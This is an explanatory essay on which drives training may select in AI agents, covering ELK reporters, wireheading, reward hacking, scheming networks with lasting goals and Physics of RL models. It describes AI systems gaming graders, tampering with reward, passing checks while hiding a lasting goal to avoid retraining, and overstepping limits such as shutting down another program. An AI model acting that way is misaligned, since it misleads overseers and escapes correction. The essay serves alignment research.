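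A translator for one concept could be very short, since it might only have to check whether the 38th variable equals the 187th. The simulator, however, needs a complete model of how a person understands the scene.

But the simulator's length depends only on the person, while the translator's can grow with the system. If the system represents rigid objects, "the diamond is in the vault" is easy to extract. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the translation takes progressively more steps. Suppose the person's model takes a million bits and the questions involve 100 concepts. The translator is shorter only if the concepts take fewer than 10,000 bits each to translate, on average. Christiano and colleagues find no obvious upper limit on the translation's length, though they admit that the physical example is not very realistic.

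Penalising computation time is somewhat more likely to favour the translator. The simulator has to reason through the scene as a person would, even for one question, whereas the translator can reuse what the system has already worked out. This advantage could also disappear, because looking things up may itself be slow in a system with 10 trillion variables, and the scenes used in training may be easy for a person to interpret. Harder questions would help only if the translator could answer them and the simulator couldn't, and both might fail to read an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues still consider this approach less clearly refuted than a penalty on length.

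Sometimes what a person will believe is settled before the truth is. Suppose a thief rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and only later decides whether to steal it. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly could stop once it had established either that the diamond would be safe or that the person would think so. It would then report a safe diamond before the system had worked out whether the theft took place.

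Another proposal would have rewarded reporters whose answers varied with the system's internal state, on the assumption that a simulator would ignore much of that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a simulator uses the internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers would vary with the internal state but would not reflect what had happened to the diamond.

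These arguments describe what could happen in the worst case, not what is likely to happen. They apply less directly to a pretrained language model, which has learned both the facts and people's opinions of them from human text. Such a model doesn't have to build a human simulator from nothing and may not need a long translation, so K(translator | w₀) and K(simulator | w₀) could both be small. Christiano and colleagues allow that large language models may mostly use human concepts, but they also think it's possible that some of the models' processing is quite alien and has no short explanation.

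The comparison then depends on the grader. Predicting a crude grader can be much easier than getting the task right, for example when a test checks only that a function returns a number. Predicting a careful expert is harder because her verdict usually depends on the truth, so the network has to know both the right answer and which mistakes she would miss. A better grader therefore makes grader approval harder to carry out. It also reduces the corrections that user intent needs.

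### Rival explanations of reward

An agent that tries to learn its goal from reward faces a similar ambiguity. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. If its developers send a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute this, since a reward has been sent whenever the agent receives one.

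A calculation with the coding agent shows how the evidence accumulates. Let W be the hypothesis that correct code is what counts and that the score reports it with occasional errors. Let M be the hypothesis that the score itself is what counts. After data D, the odds are

P(M | D)/P(W | D) = P(M)/P(W) × P(D | M)/P(D | W).

If every test is right and W allows for almost no errors, the last ratio stays close to 1 and the result depends on the starting odds. If 100 of 10,000 episodes reward faulty code, M fits all of them, while W must count those 100 as errors. With an error rate of 1%, W gives the record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹⁰⁰ × 0.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁸⁰⁸, which corresponds to the same 808 bits that user intent needed for its list of exceptions. W can save most of those bits if it includes a short explanation of the errors, such as that test writers sometimes forget part of a tariff. An agent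 that can spot the faulty tests in advance doesn't have to treat them as random.

The two hypotheses lead to different actions once the agent can affect the score directly. An agent that accepts M has a reason to take control of whatever sends the reward, which researchers often call wireheading. The 2019 paper on reward tampering compares this to James Olds and Peter Milner's 1954 experiments, in which electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains raised the animals' "reward" without the food or company that normally produces it.

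This analysis may be right about the agent's beliefs and still not describe a trained network. The agent treats its goal as unknown and uses reward as evidence about it. In ordinary training, reward changes the network's weights, and the network may never use it as evidence. A person can predict that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it, because predicting the feeling isn't the same as wanting the drug. Similarly, a network could represent M accurately and continue to write correct code. Cohen and colleagues give a good reason to think that M will always remain among the goals that fit the data, but whether training selects M depends on the network's inductive bias.

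### Reasoning about reward in trained models

There is direct evidence that some trained models reason about their graders. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, includes examples of reward-seeking reasoning that arose naturally, whereas Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set out to create it. In August 2026 METR reported that OpenAI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly interested in how its scorer worked. Redwood Research also describes signs of reward-seeking in current models, but gives no figures.

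These cases are strong evidence that a grader is not too obscure for a network to represent or to mention in its plans. They are much weaker evidence about which drive controls the agent. If an agent is instructed to get a high score on an evaluation, finding out how the scorer works is part of completing the task. An agent driven by user intent might also study a scorer to learn what the user cares about. Collections of examples also don't show how common the behaviour is.

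A model could also seek reward without writing anything about it. Redwood Research notes that a network can store conclusions from its reasoning about reward and reuse them, so it behaves as though it wanted a high return without repeating the reasoning for every action. Storing a conclusion such as "long answers score well here" saves time but takes some bits. If the grader changes, the network has to reason again or keep acting on an outdated conclusion.

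### Outcomes assigned by the task

The assigned form of outcome pursuit takes its goal from the prompt, as task completion does. Once the stated condition holds, a model driven by task completion has nothing left to gain, while one driven by outcome pursuit still favours anything that makes the outcome more likely or makes it last longer.

Suppose an agent has restored a website and estimates a 99% chance that the site will stay online overnight. A further change to the server would raise this to 99.5%. If the agent is driven by task completion, the change is worth nothing to it because the site is already up. An agent driven by outcome pursuit would value the change a little, and the next improvement too, because the probability never quite reaches 100%. It would stop only when its time ran out or when the downsides of another step outweighed the gain.

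If the prompt asks for the site to be restored without changing the database, task completion includes that limit on method. An agent that pursues only the outcome would treat the limit as an obstacle. It might also free up memory by shutting down a colleague's program that the prompt didn't mention. An agent that pursues user intent wouldn't do this because the user would object, but predicting the objection requires a model of the user, which outcome pursuit doesn't need.

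The pointer for outcome pursuit may be slightly shorter than the one for task completion, since it leaves out the rule for stopping and some of the limits. But in training, episodes end and graders often penalise unrequested changes, so an agent that ignores these limits loses reward. Correcting for that could take more bits than the shorter pointer saves.

Outcome pursuit requires more knowledge of the world than task completion does. The agent has to predict what will happen after it has finished, including what other people and programs will do. It also has to distinguish the outcome from the evidence for it, which can be difficult. For example, a system that predicts images from a camera in a vault may need far fewer bits to represent "the camera shows a diamond" than "the diamond is there".

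A coding agent has the same problem with text. It finds out that a website is online when a tool prints a message saying so. A drive to make the tool print that message would fit every episode in which the tool was accurate. The real outcome should still be easy for a pretrained model to represent, because people write about websites much more often than about monitoring tools' messages. But training could favour the drive to produce the message if the grader checks nothing else.

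### A lasting goal and its reasons for scoring well

The lasting form of outcome pursuit has a short goal but needs a long chain of reasoning to get from that goal to an action. Hubinger uses an analogy from Buck Shlegeris in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do what it says. Blaise Pascal would rather pursue his own studies, but he follows it closely because he fears hell. Luther corresponds to a network with a pointer to what its trainers want, and Pascal to one with a lasting goal of its own.

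Suppose a network's goal is to collect as many gold coins as possible over the long run, and it is working on the parking function. It has to recognise that this may be a training episode and that a low score would change its weights. It then has to infer that a changed network might not collect coins, predict what the grader will reward, and write that code. It should also check whether it could get more coins if it stopped cooperating now. All of this is in addition to the work that grader approval requires.

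Hubinger counts this reasoning as extra computation, not extra weights. The reasoning also updates as the network learns. When a network that wants coins learns that the trainers reward following the mother rather than the first thing it saw, it immediately switches to following the mother, because its cooperation never depended on a fixed pointer.

Carlsmith's doubt about this applies to networks that plan with many specialised habits. Those habits may not include reasoning about when to stop cooperating, in which case that reasoning would need its own parameters.

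Training might not preserve the extra reasoning. Redwood Research points out that a network with a lasting goal needs some computation to the effect of "score well only while this serves my goal". In training, scoring well always serves the goal, so the circuit that checks this condition never affects the result. It is therefore not reinforced and might decay, leaving a network that simply seeks reward.

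This argument depends on how the network stores the rule. A separate circuit that is active only when the network decides whether to defect could decay. If the decision instead uses the same planning as everything else, other tasks maintain that planning and there is no separate circuit to decay. The goal itself could also decay if the network stores the conclusion "score well" to save time, because it would then act on that conclusion directly and the coins would no longer influence what it did.

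### How much the extra reasoning matters

The lasting form is the slowest of the candidates, but the difference may be small. If an agent writes 2,000 words of reasoning on a task and 40 of them are about why a high score will help it later, the extra reasoning is 2% of the total. An agent driven by user intent could easily write more than that to work out what the user wants.

Hubinger thinks a strong preference for speed could work against lasting goals but would also make networks worse at their tasks. His evidence comes from experiments that varied the size of the internal representations in language models trained to translate. The smallest models that fitted the training data almost perfectly did worst on new data. Larger ones did better, presumably because they could use simpler methods that take more computation. Developers who want capable networks therefore have little reason to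 train the smallest or fastest network that can do the task.

The evidence is indirect because a network's size doesn't determine how long it spends on a problem. A large network can write very little before it answers, and developers can reward it for doing so. Hubinger also considers this kind of pressure, to use as little computation as possible on every input. He guesses that the network would then skip reasoning about its lasting goal on easy inputs but might still do it on hard ones. A penalty on each word of reasoning could favour grader approval over the lasting form, but it could also favour user intent over grader approval on tasks where the grader is hard to predict.

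### The hydrogen objection

Carlsmith objects that strong selection for simplicity could produce an irrelevant goal, such as maximising hydrogen. He is responding to arguments that rely on the goal being short. Those arguments also assume that the order in which the network learns things hardly matters.

People who expect lasting goals usually predict something less strange, such as a network that comes to pursue gold things or follow its curiosity for all time, after training in which gold or curiosity was useful. Carlsmith suggests a human parallel for the idea that concepts become easier to use when they matter in training. "Threat" seems a simple concept to people and "hydrogen" doesn't, plausibly because threats mattered much more to our ancestors. But the same effect would shorten the pointers to the grader's score and the stated task.

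Strong selection for simplicity causes a second problem for the lasting form. A network with a lasting goal scores well to protect that goal. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, a network whose goal isn't already the simplest will lose it however well it performs, so it has less reason to cooperate. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's reply that the network might reason that it should be the sort of model that scores well, since there is some chance that training's biases favour it. Carlsmith isn't sure why a network would believe this if it could tell that a simpler goal was available.

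If each bit makes a large difference to what training selects, proponents of the short goal should expect goals like hydrogen. If each bit makes a small difference, they can avoid that prediction, but then a pointer that is 7 to 12 bits shorter gives little reason to expect a lasting goal. A more promising argument for lasting goals would rely on what the network learns first and how training then changes it.

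### The modelling needs of all four drives

The drives differ in how far ahead the network has to plan as much as they differ in what it has to model. For grader approval, this depends on what the network treats as one episode. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which may not match a single conversation. If developers separately reward an agent for admitting faults in its earlier work, the admission is a separate episode. An agent that added the exception to the parking code would then have a reason to add it and another to admit it afterwards. If the network treated months of use as one episode, grader approval would require planning over months.

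The table compares the drives in their pure forms, for a pretrained network. The speed entries are rough judgements about a typical task, since a vague request or an unfamiliar grader could change the order.

| Drive | Model of the world | Model of the user | Model of the grader | Planning horizon | Speed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader approval | Whatever affects the score | Only as far as the user's wishes affect the score | Detailed: which grader applies and how it scores | One episode, or the return on one action | Moderate: the network has to identify the grader and predict its score |
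| Task completion | The task and its tools | Enough to interpret the instructions | None, unless the instructions mention the grader | Until the stated condition holds | Low if the condition is clear |
| User intent | The task and its effects on the user | Detailed: wishes, beliefs and likely objections | Little | Usually the task, or longer if the user cares about later effects | Moderate: the network may have to investigate what the user left unsaid |
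| Outcome pursuit, assigned form | Wide: anything that could change the outcome, including after the task | Enough to identify the outcome | Little | As long as the outcome could still change | Moderate, and higher if the network keeps looking for improvements |
| Outcome pursuit, lasting form | Widest: the lasting outcome, how training changes the network, and what may happen after training | Only as far as the score or later plans require | As detailed as for grader approval | Beyond the end of training | Highest: the work of grader approval, plus reasoning about why a high score helps and when to stop cooperating |

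## How training would choose among the drives

Predicting which drive training would favor requires combining the number of bits each drive takes to specify with the reward it earns, the tests that developers run before release, and the order in which the network learns. A drive that takes few bits may still earn too little reward to survive training, and training may favor a drive that takes more bits because the network already acted on it at the start.

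### Selection by behaviour

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a framework for this called the behavioral selection model. It treats a network as a collection of computations whose influence on its actions can grow or shrink. A computation has a lot of influence if removing it would change what the network does in many situations. Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations behind actions that score well, so a drive gains influence when the actions it favours cause it to be reinforced.

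For the coding agent, this process is a chain of causes. The agent's code determines the test results and the reward model's score, which determine the reward. The reward determines how much influence a drive has after training, and that influence affects what the released system brings about. Grader approval aims at the reward itself. The lasting form of outcome pursuit aims at a later link, which the network can reach only if its drive survives. A patchwork aims at earlier links, such as passing visible tests and scoring well on the reward model. All three can earn the maximum reward in training.

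Reward can also strengthen a drive that doesn't aim at anything on this chain. Suppose a network seeks a high number in the log file that records its scores. Writing better code raises both the number and the reward, so training strengthens the drive. But a more capable network might learn to edit the file, which can raise the number without any reward, and training would then stop favouring the drive.

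Since several drives can earn the same reward, the model also needs a prior, which covers everything else that makes one drive more likely than another. The combination resembles Bayesian inference:

probability of a drive ∝ prior × effect of selection by reward.

Training usually stops well before it finds the highest-scoring behaviour, so it won't necessarily select the drive with the highest reward. Many current models probably finish training without trying exploits that would have earned them more reward.

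Considerations in the prior favour different drives. Simplicity favours one general drive over many separate habits, but speed favours the habits. Speed also favours grader approval over a lasting goal, and unused reasoning about a lasting goal tends to decay until reward becomes an end in itself. On the other hand, lasting goals are favoured by the large number of possible ones. Salience favours user intent, because developers write at length about the behaviour they want and train models on those descriptions. The behavioral selection model doesn't specify how much weight each consideration deserves, so an estimate in bits is only one input.

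One of the two researchers conceded in 2026 that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on an AI system's motives. People's motives, similarly, owe a great deal to culture as well as to evolution. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how a similar process could change a system after release. If one copy adopted an ambitious goal while working on a task, it could pass that goal to other copies through shared memory, even though training had never rewarded the goal. So a prediction about the drive a network has at the end of training may not hold after months of use.

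### When the grader is wrong

User intent loses reward whenever the grader prefers something that the user wouldn't want. How much this matters depends on what kind of mistakes the grader makes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a grader that accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. Its measure of quality is

J = TPR − FPR,

where TPR is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and FPR is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The analysis covers GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task. If J is above zero, wrong answers eventually disappear, and if J is below zero, they take over. At exactly zero, training has no tendency in either direction. The researchers added artificial errors to the grading of Python programs and found the same boundary. Above zero, *Rate or Fate?* reports, the errors mainly affected how fast the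 model learned and not what it learned.

A grader can be very good on average and still train a network to exploit the tests that the network recognises as faulty. A grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, so on average it should favour user intent. But a network that can recognise faulty tests can learn a different response to them. On the faulty parking test alone, correct code always fails and code with the odd exception always passes, so TPR is 0, FPR is 1 and J is −1.

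Training could produce this behaviour by changing what the network believes about users rather than its drive. Redwood Research describes a model that still regards itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe that users want whatever earns reward. This model would add the exception to the parking code, as a network driven by grader approval would. But it might stop if someone convinced it that the user didn't want exceptions, while a network driven by grader approval would stop only if it expected a lower score. The mistaken belief could take few bits to specify, because the network keeps its existing pointer to user intent.

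Developers can reduce the penalty on user intent by improving the grader, though this gets harder as tasks become more difficult to check. They can also use inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits or requests the unwanted behaviour. If the prompt tells the coding agent to pass every test, including wrong ones, then passing the wrong tests is what the user asked for, so user intent earns the full reward. The method helps only if the prompt covers the exploits the network finds.

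### Tests outside training

Developers also decide which networks to release, and they often change the training when they dislike the result. They can use graders that they kept out of training to look for problems. For example, an engineer who read the parking code carefully would notice the exception, even if the reward model had hardly penalised it. These checks favour user intent if developers act on what they find.

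In one proposed check, which Redwood Research calls an honest test, developers give the network real control over its own training in an isolated environment, including the power to set its reward to the maximum. They tell it truthfully what they are offering. A network that pursues only reward in the current episode should accept, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterwards. A network with a lasting goal should refuse, because retraining could remove that goal. An influence-seeker, which acts to keep its present drives shaping the system's behaviour, should also refuse.

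This example uses invented numbers to show what such checks could do. The prior weights are 50 for user intent and 25 for each of the other two drives. User intent loses the most weight in training because the grader has faults. The lasting form loses some because the network occasionally reasons badly about how to protect its goal.

| Drive | Prior weight | Training multiplies it by | Share after training | Chance of passing the checks | Share among networks that pass |
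|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User intent | 50 | 0.4 | 31% | 90% | 46% |
| Grader approval | 25 | 1.0 | 38% | 20% | 13% |
| Outcome pursuit, lasting form | 25 | 0.8 | 31% | 80% | 41% |

The checks make user intent the most likely drive, but they also raise the share of the lasting form from 31% to 41%. Any check that mainly detects open reward-seeking will have this effect, because it removes an easily noticed competing drive and leaves one that is harder to notice. To lower that share, developers would need a check that the lasting form often fails, but a network with that drive has a reason to pass every check it recognises.

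Honest tests could also miss reward-seeking, because a network may suspect that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it accepts an offer of reward, before it receives the reward. Training it to refuse such offers could simply teach it to disbelieve them. Redwood Research expects competition to make this worse, since a company that keeps finding problems must release a visibly flawed model, train against the warning signs, or fall behind its rivals.

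Ordinary checks don't seem to remove the problem in current models. Redwood Research judges that behaviour such as hard-coding test answers and playing down problems increasingly resembles a drive to do well in training and evaluations, although it is still somewhat incoherent. However, a collection of separate habits could produce much of the same behaviour.

### How reasoning about reward could spread

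*Physics of RL* uses a small mathematical model to ask when reinforcement learning would make reward-seeking common. It divides a network's attempts at a task into those in which the network reasons about the grader and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it doesn't. Let p be the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, s₁ the average reward with it, and s₀ the average reward without it. The expected reward is

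R = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀.

Training changes the log-odds of p, which are ln(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to how much the change would raise R. The push on the log-odds is therefore

p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀).

Suppose the network reasons about the grader in one attempt out of 1,000, and earns a reward of 0.7 when it does and 0.5 when it doesn't. The gap is 0.2, and the push is 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.2, or about 0.0002. The push is small because training can reinforce the reasoning only in the rare attempts that contain it.

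Meanwhile, the network is getting better at the task without reasoning about the grader, which *Physics of RL* calls local skill. If s₀ is also modelled through its log-odds, the push on those log-odds is (1 − p)s₀(1 − s₀). In this example that is about 0.25, more than a thousand times the push towards reward-seeking. As s₀ rises, the gap between it and s₁ narrows, and if s₀ passes s₁, training starts to make reward-seeking less common.

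Reward-seeking can still win on a single task if local skill improves slowly, or if the network's skill at exploiting its knowledge of the grader improves fast enough to stay ahead. In the model, a skill's learnability is the speed at which it improves. Redwood Research expects reward-seeking systems to adapt quickly to new graders, because they mainly have to update their beliefs about what earns reward and then work out how to get it. A commenter on *Physics of RL* suggests that habits tied to a particular context could also have the advantage, since they might bring the most effective strategies to mind.

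Training on many environments, or kinds of task, changes the comparison if reward-seeking transfers between them. With N similar environments, and if an update in one has a fraction c of its effect in each of the others, the push grows by a factor of

m = 1 + (N − 1)c.

With 100 environments and a transfer of 0.5, m is 50.5 and the push towards reward-seeking rises from about 0.0002 to 0.0101. Even if local skill doesn't transfer at all, the push towards it in each environment is about 25 times as large, at 0.25. But the push towards reward-seeking grows with p, so a small increase in p makes the next increase faster.

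Critical diversity is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates by the end of training. A simplified calculation shows how it depends on the starting value of p. While p is small, its rate of growth is roughly m·p²·(s₁ − s₀). This gives

1/p(0) − 1/p(t) ≈ m·G,

where G is the gap between s₁ and s₀, added up over time until local skill closes it. Reward-seeking takes off if m·G reaches about 1/p(0) before then. If s₁ stays at 0.7, s₀ starts at 0.5 and both pushes act at the same speed, G is about 0.34. Starting from p = 0.001, with a transfer of 0.5, reward-seeking would need about 6,000 environments. Starting from p = 0.01, it would need only about 600.

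This matches the pattern in *Physics of RL*, where critical diversity plotted against the starting probability is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes. Simulations in which the environments differed gave a similar pattern. But the number of environments needed depends heavily on the settings. If local skill improved a tenth as fast, G would be ten times as large, and about 600 environments would be enough even from p = 0.001.

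The same equations apply to other general drives. A pretrained assistant may already reason about what the user wants in 30% of its attempts. If that reasoning also raised the reward by 0.2, the push towards user intent would be 0.042, about 200 times the push towards reward-seeking at p = 0.001. Diverse training could therefore strengthen user intent first. Reward-seeking would raise the reward more where graders make exploitable mistakes, but it would have to make up for a much lower starting frequency.

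### What the model of reward-seeking leaves out

*Physics of RL* has no measurements from trained networks to support its equations. It assumes that the effects of different environments simply add up and that both ways of working can eventually reach full reward. It also treats reward-seeking as one quantity, although a network might reason about unit tests much more readily than about human raters.

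Another assumption is that better local skill doesn't improve the rewards from reward-seeking. This is unlikely to hold for a coding agent, which still has to write a program after it has worked out what the grader wants. If local skill raised s₁ as well as s₀, the gap would last longer and reward-seeking would win more easily.

A commenter objects that the model contains no cost for learning or using a skill. If reward-seeking works in every environment, one general skill could replace many local ones at a lower total cost, so it should win even if it starts out rare. But if it relies on the local skill in each environment anyway, it adds an expense and may not be worth learning. One could include the cost by changing the push to

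p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀ − κ),

where κ is the extra cost of reward-seeking, measured in units of reward. For example, κ would be 0.05 if the reasoning added 100 words and each word carried a penalty of 0.0005. A gap of 0.2 would then have the effect of a gap of 0.15. If reward-seeking replaced more expensive local skills, κ would be negative. A cost in bits is harder to include, because nobody knows how much reward training would give up to save one bit. Without a cost term, bits can affect the result only through the starting value of p or the speed of learning.

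Other comments question what reward-seeking means in the model. It can't be defined as whatever transfers between environments, because arithmetic also transfers and has nothing to do with graders. One reader also distinguishes planning ahead from treating the grader as something the agent can change. A health assistant rewarded for its user's step count could make an elaborate plan to force the user to walk, or it could tamper with the counter. The reply in the discussion is that *Physics of RL* leaves open how the network represents reward. We therefore couldn't tell from a high value of p whether the network would behave well after training.

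### When two drives earn the same reward

If the tests are right and two drives earn the same reward, the push towards reward-seeking in *Physics of RL* is zero. A model with several competing options can still favour one of them. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a 2026 analysis by an AI safety research group, the push on option i is

πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where πᵢ is the option's current probability, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. Suppose a network acts on user intent in 20% of attempts and on grader approval in 10%, earning 1 point in either case, and fails in the remaining 70%. The average reward is 0.3, so the pushes are 0.14 and 0.07. User intent started with twice the probability and gets twice the push, so its lead grows. *Rate or Fate?* finds the same effect in its analysis of GRPO, where the equally good option with the highest initial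 probability wins.

The lead grows more slowly as the network improves, because its growth rate is the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by 1 − r̄. Further training on the same tasks would therefore mostly preserve the existing mix in a network that already succeeds in 99% of attempts. Chance also affects the mix when training uses small batches of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with two equally common options ended with very different mixes, depending on which option appeared more often in the first few batches.

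A difference in reward can eventually overcome the initial advantage. Geodesic considers a network that can solve 80% of its tasks properly but can exploit the grader on all of them, so proper work earns an average reward of 0.8 and exploitation earns 1. If exploitation starts out rare, the network may learn to do the tasks properly first. Suppose it then works properly 99% of the time and exploits the grader 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.802, so the push on proper work is about −0.002 and the push on exploitation is about +0.002. Exploitation therefore takes over with enough training.

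Geodesic also applied the equations to motives that lead to the same actions in training. Runs with different initial mixtures of a good and a bad motive had identical learning curves but behaved differently on new tasks. These results come from a model with one task and a few options, so they don't establish whether or how quickly a language model's drives would change.

Estimates of simplicity could be useful if drives with shorter pointers are more common before reinforcement learning begins. Even a small saving in bits could then matter, because reinforcement learning would amplify the initial difference. But assistant training could easily make a drive more common than you would expect from its pointer length.

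### One general drive or a patchwork

The same amplification could happen separately in each context, leaving a network with different drives for different kinds of work. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* quotes John Wentworth's argument that training can probably rule this out. He argues that a search process with a simple objective is much more compact than a collection of habits for particular situations, because it stores one method for finding good actions instead of the actions themselves. The difference in size should be greatest when the network is trained on a huge variety of tasks, since a few habits may be enough for a single task.

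*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that a shorter program can be a worse choice when computation is limited. A chess program that checks every continuation is an extreme case, because it fits on one page but would take far too long to run. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each pass, perhaps 50 steps in sequence, so any it uses to compare possible actions is unavailable for better habits. Search might still work better on tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving random mazes.

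Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. In the reply, the word mainly refers to methods that evaluate many candidates before choosing one. Wentworth includes any general method of finding a way to achieve a given goal, such as breaking a problem into parts or using an analogy. People often solve problems this way after considering only a few possibilities. The limit on computation also restricts agents less when they write thousands of words of reasoning, because they can compare options in the text.

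But a general planner could use a short rule to choose its goal by context, such as satisfying the grader in coding tasks and doing what the user wants in conversation, rather than keep one permanent goal. This would take 44 bits, using the illustrative pointers of 20 bits for grader approval and 14 for user intent, plus perhaps 10 bits to recognise a coding task. That is more than either drive alone, but far less than the 808 bits needed to list 100 exceptions. Compactness is therefore a stronger reason to expect general planning than to expect a single drive.

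A model that Anthropic researchers trained in 2025 roughly fit this pattern, exploiting graders in coding tasks but behaving well in chat. The researchers built it to study such behaviour, so it shows that the combination is possible but not how often ordinary training produces it. Its behaviour also doesn't prove that it had two drives, since a network driven only by grader approval might predict that honest answers would score best in chat.

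A patchwork's weakness on unfamiliar tasks also matters during training. In a new environment, the network may have no suitable habit but still be able to work out what would earn reward. Each success would then strengthen that general reasoning as well as any new habit.

### Path dependence

Hubinger says in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that researchers don't understand inductive biases well, so he considers two scenarios. With low path dependence, training runs produce similar networks, and a preference for simplicity could largely determine what kind. With high path dependence, the result depends on what the network learned first, and a simpler drive may never replace one already established.

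In the second scenario, the network begins with rough drives that usually lead to reward. Training improves these drives while the network learns more about the world. As a drive gets closer to the right one, training corrects it less often, because a drive that is wrong in 1% of episodes is corrected in only 1% of them. If the network then comes to understand its own training, it may perform well to protect the drive it has. Its remaining errors would disappear, and training would stop correcting the drive. The lasting form of outcome pursuit could arise this way even if it wasn't the simplest option.

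Language models don't follow this order exactly, because pretraining comes first. A model may therefore understand its training before developers can correct every drive. But it also doesn't have to build a concept of user intent through many small corrections. If assistant training makes the user-intent drive common, path dependence could preserve it.

Early penalties could also have lasting effects. Suppose the coding agent adds a crude exception for three hours of parking, and the reward model repeatedly gives it a very low score. The agent may stop trying exceptions, although a better-disguised one would have earned more than correct code. If the first exception had happened to score well, the agent might have kept refining it.

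Both scenarios can occur within the same training process. In Geodesic's equations, when one option earns more reward than the others, every run that starts with some chance of trying it ends up there, given enough training. When the best options earn the same reward, the result depends on the starting point or early chance events. Path dependence should therefore matter most for choices between drives that the grader can't distinguish. It also matters for other choices if training ends before the higher-reward drive has caught up.

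### Do more possible goals make a drive more likely?

A different argument for lasting goals relies on their number. Its general form, as described in *counting arguments in ai safety*, is that if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. In the case Carlsmith discusses, a huge variety of lasting goals could lead a network to perform well in training, while far fewer goals match what its developers wanted. A network picked at random from those with any of these goals would probably have a lasting goal of its own.

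Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject inferring how probable a kind of goal is from how many goals of that kind there are. Similar reasoning would predict that neural networks almost always fail on new data, because most functions that fit the training examples give wrong answers elsewhere. In the Boolean experiments of Mingard and colleagues, networks could still succeed on new data because training was more likely to choose some of those functions than others.

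Some readers think the comparison proves less than this. One points out that networks did often fail on new data until researchers found ways to prevent it, so the count may have been a useful warning. Developers don't yet have an equally well-tested way to prevent unwanted drives. Another agrees that giving every goal the same probability is a poor assumption, and considers even a looser version of the argument weak evidence for lasting goals.

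An experiment by Langosco and others suggests a more moderate expectation. They trained an agent in a video game where a coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to keep running right. It had learned the wrong goal, but not an arbitrary one, because running right had worked throughout training.

Counting can still contribute to an estimate if each goal has a weight that reflects its cost. Suppose the simplest suitable lasting goal has an 8-bit pointer and another 100 have 12-bit pointers. If each extra bit halves a goal's weight, their combined weight is

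2⁻⁸ + 100 × 2⁻¹² ≈ 0.028,

which is the weight of a single goal with a pointer of about 5 bits. The additional goals are worth about 3 bits, far less than a raw count of 101 to 1 might suggest. User intent and grader approval should get the same treatment, because each has several versions that would fit the training data.

Even these weights could exaggerate the advantage, because goals that the network could represent but never acts on would not make the lasting form any more common at the start.

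## Testing the estimates in trained networks

Researchers can check estimates like these by training networks on tasks that fit several goals, then measuring which goal each network learned, how large a change to the weights that goal required and how much data it took to learn. The closest experiments so far involve language models that learned to give bad advice and game-playing agents. The results suggest that training often produces a general rule rather than a conditional one, but they don't show how the four drives rank.

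### What game-playing agents learned

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that learned to run right instead of collecting a coin. The game, CoinRun, gave a reward only for reaching the coin, so the grader was correct. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but went to the wrong place. Goal misgeneralisation is the term for this kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

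An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent meets the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the first agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from having partly learned the right goal.

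Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. A little data that separated the two goals offset much of any advantage running right had. Correction cost may explain this. In 100,000 levels, listing 2,000 exceptions to "run right" would take about 14,000 bits, while "go to the coin" covers them all.

Running right may have had that advantage because it was simpler, but nobody measured the cost of either goal before training. Langosco and colleagues also suggest that agents favour goals they can reach more often. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect even those it had no use for. "Collect keys" isn't obviously a shorter goal than "open chests", but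 the agent had more opportunities to pursue it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned a simple goal before a more complex one. In the paper's Tree Gridworld, the agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. It learned continuously, with no resets. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything. As it improved, it chopped trees even when few were left, and in most copies of the world it destroyed them all. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to chop trees only when at least seven were standing.

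Simplicity may not be the main reason for this order. While the agent was still clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so nothing in its experience favored learning the condition. The 256 copies of the world also shared one agent, which makes them much weaker evidence than 256 separate training runs. In other runs, the researchers stopped trees from growing back once they were all gone. The agent still destroyed them all and could then never learn the better rule. An early drive can therefore remove the experience that would have corrected it.

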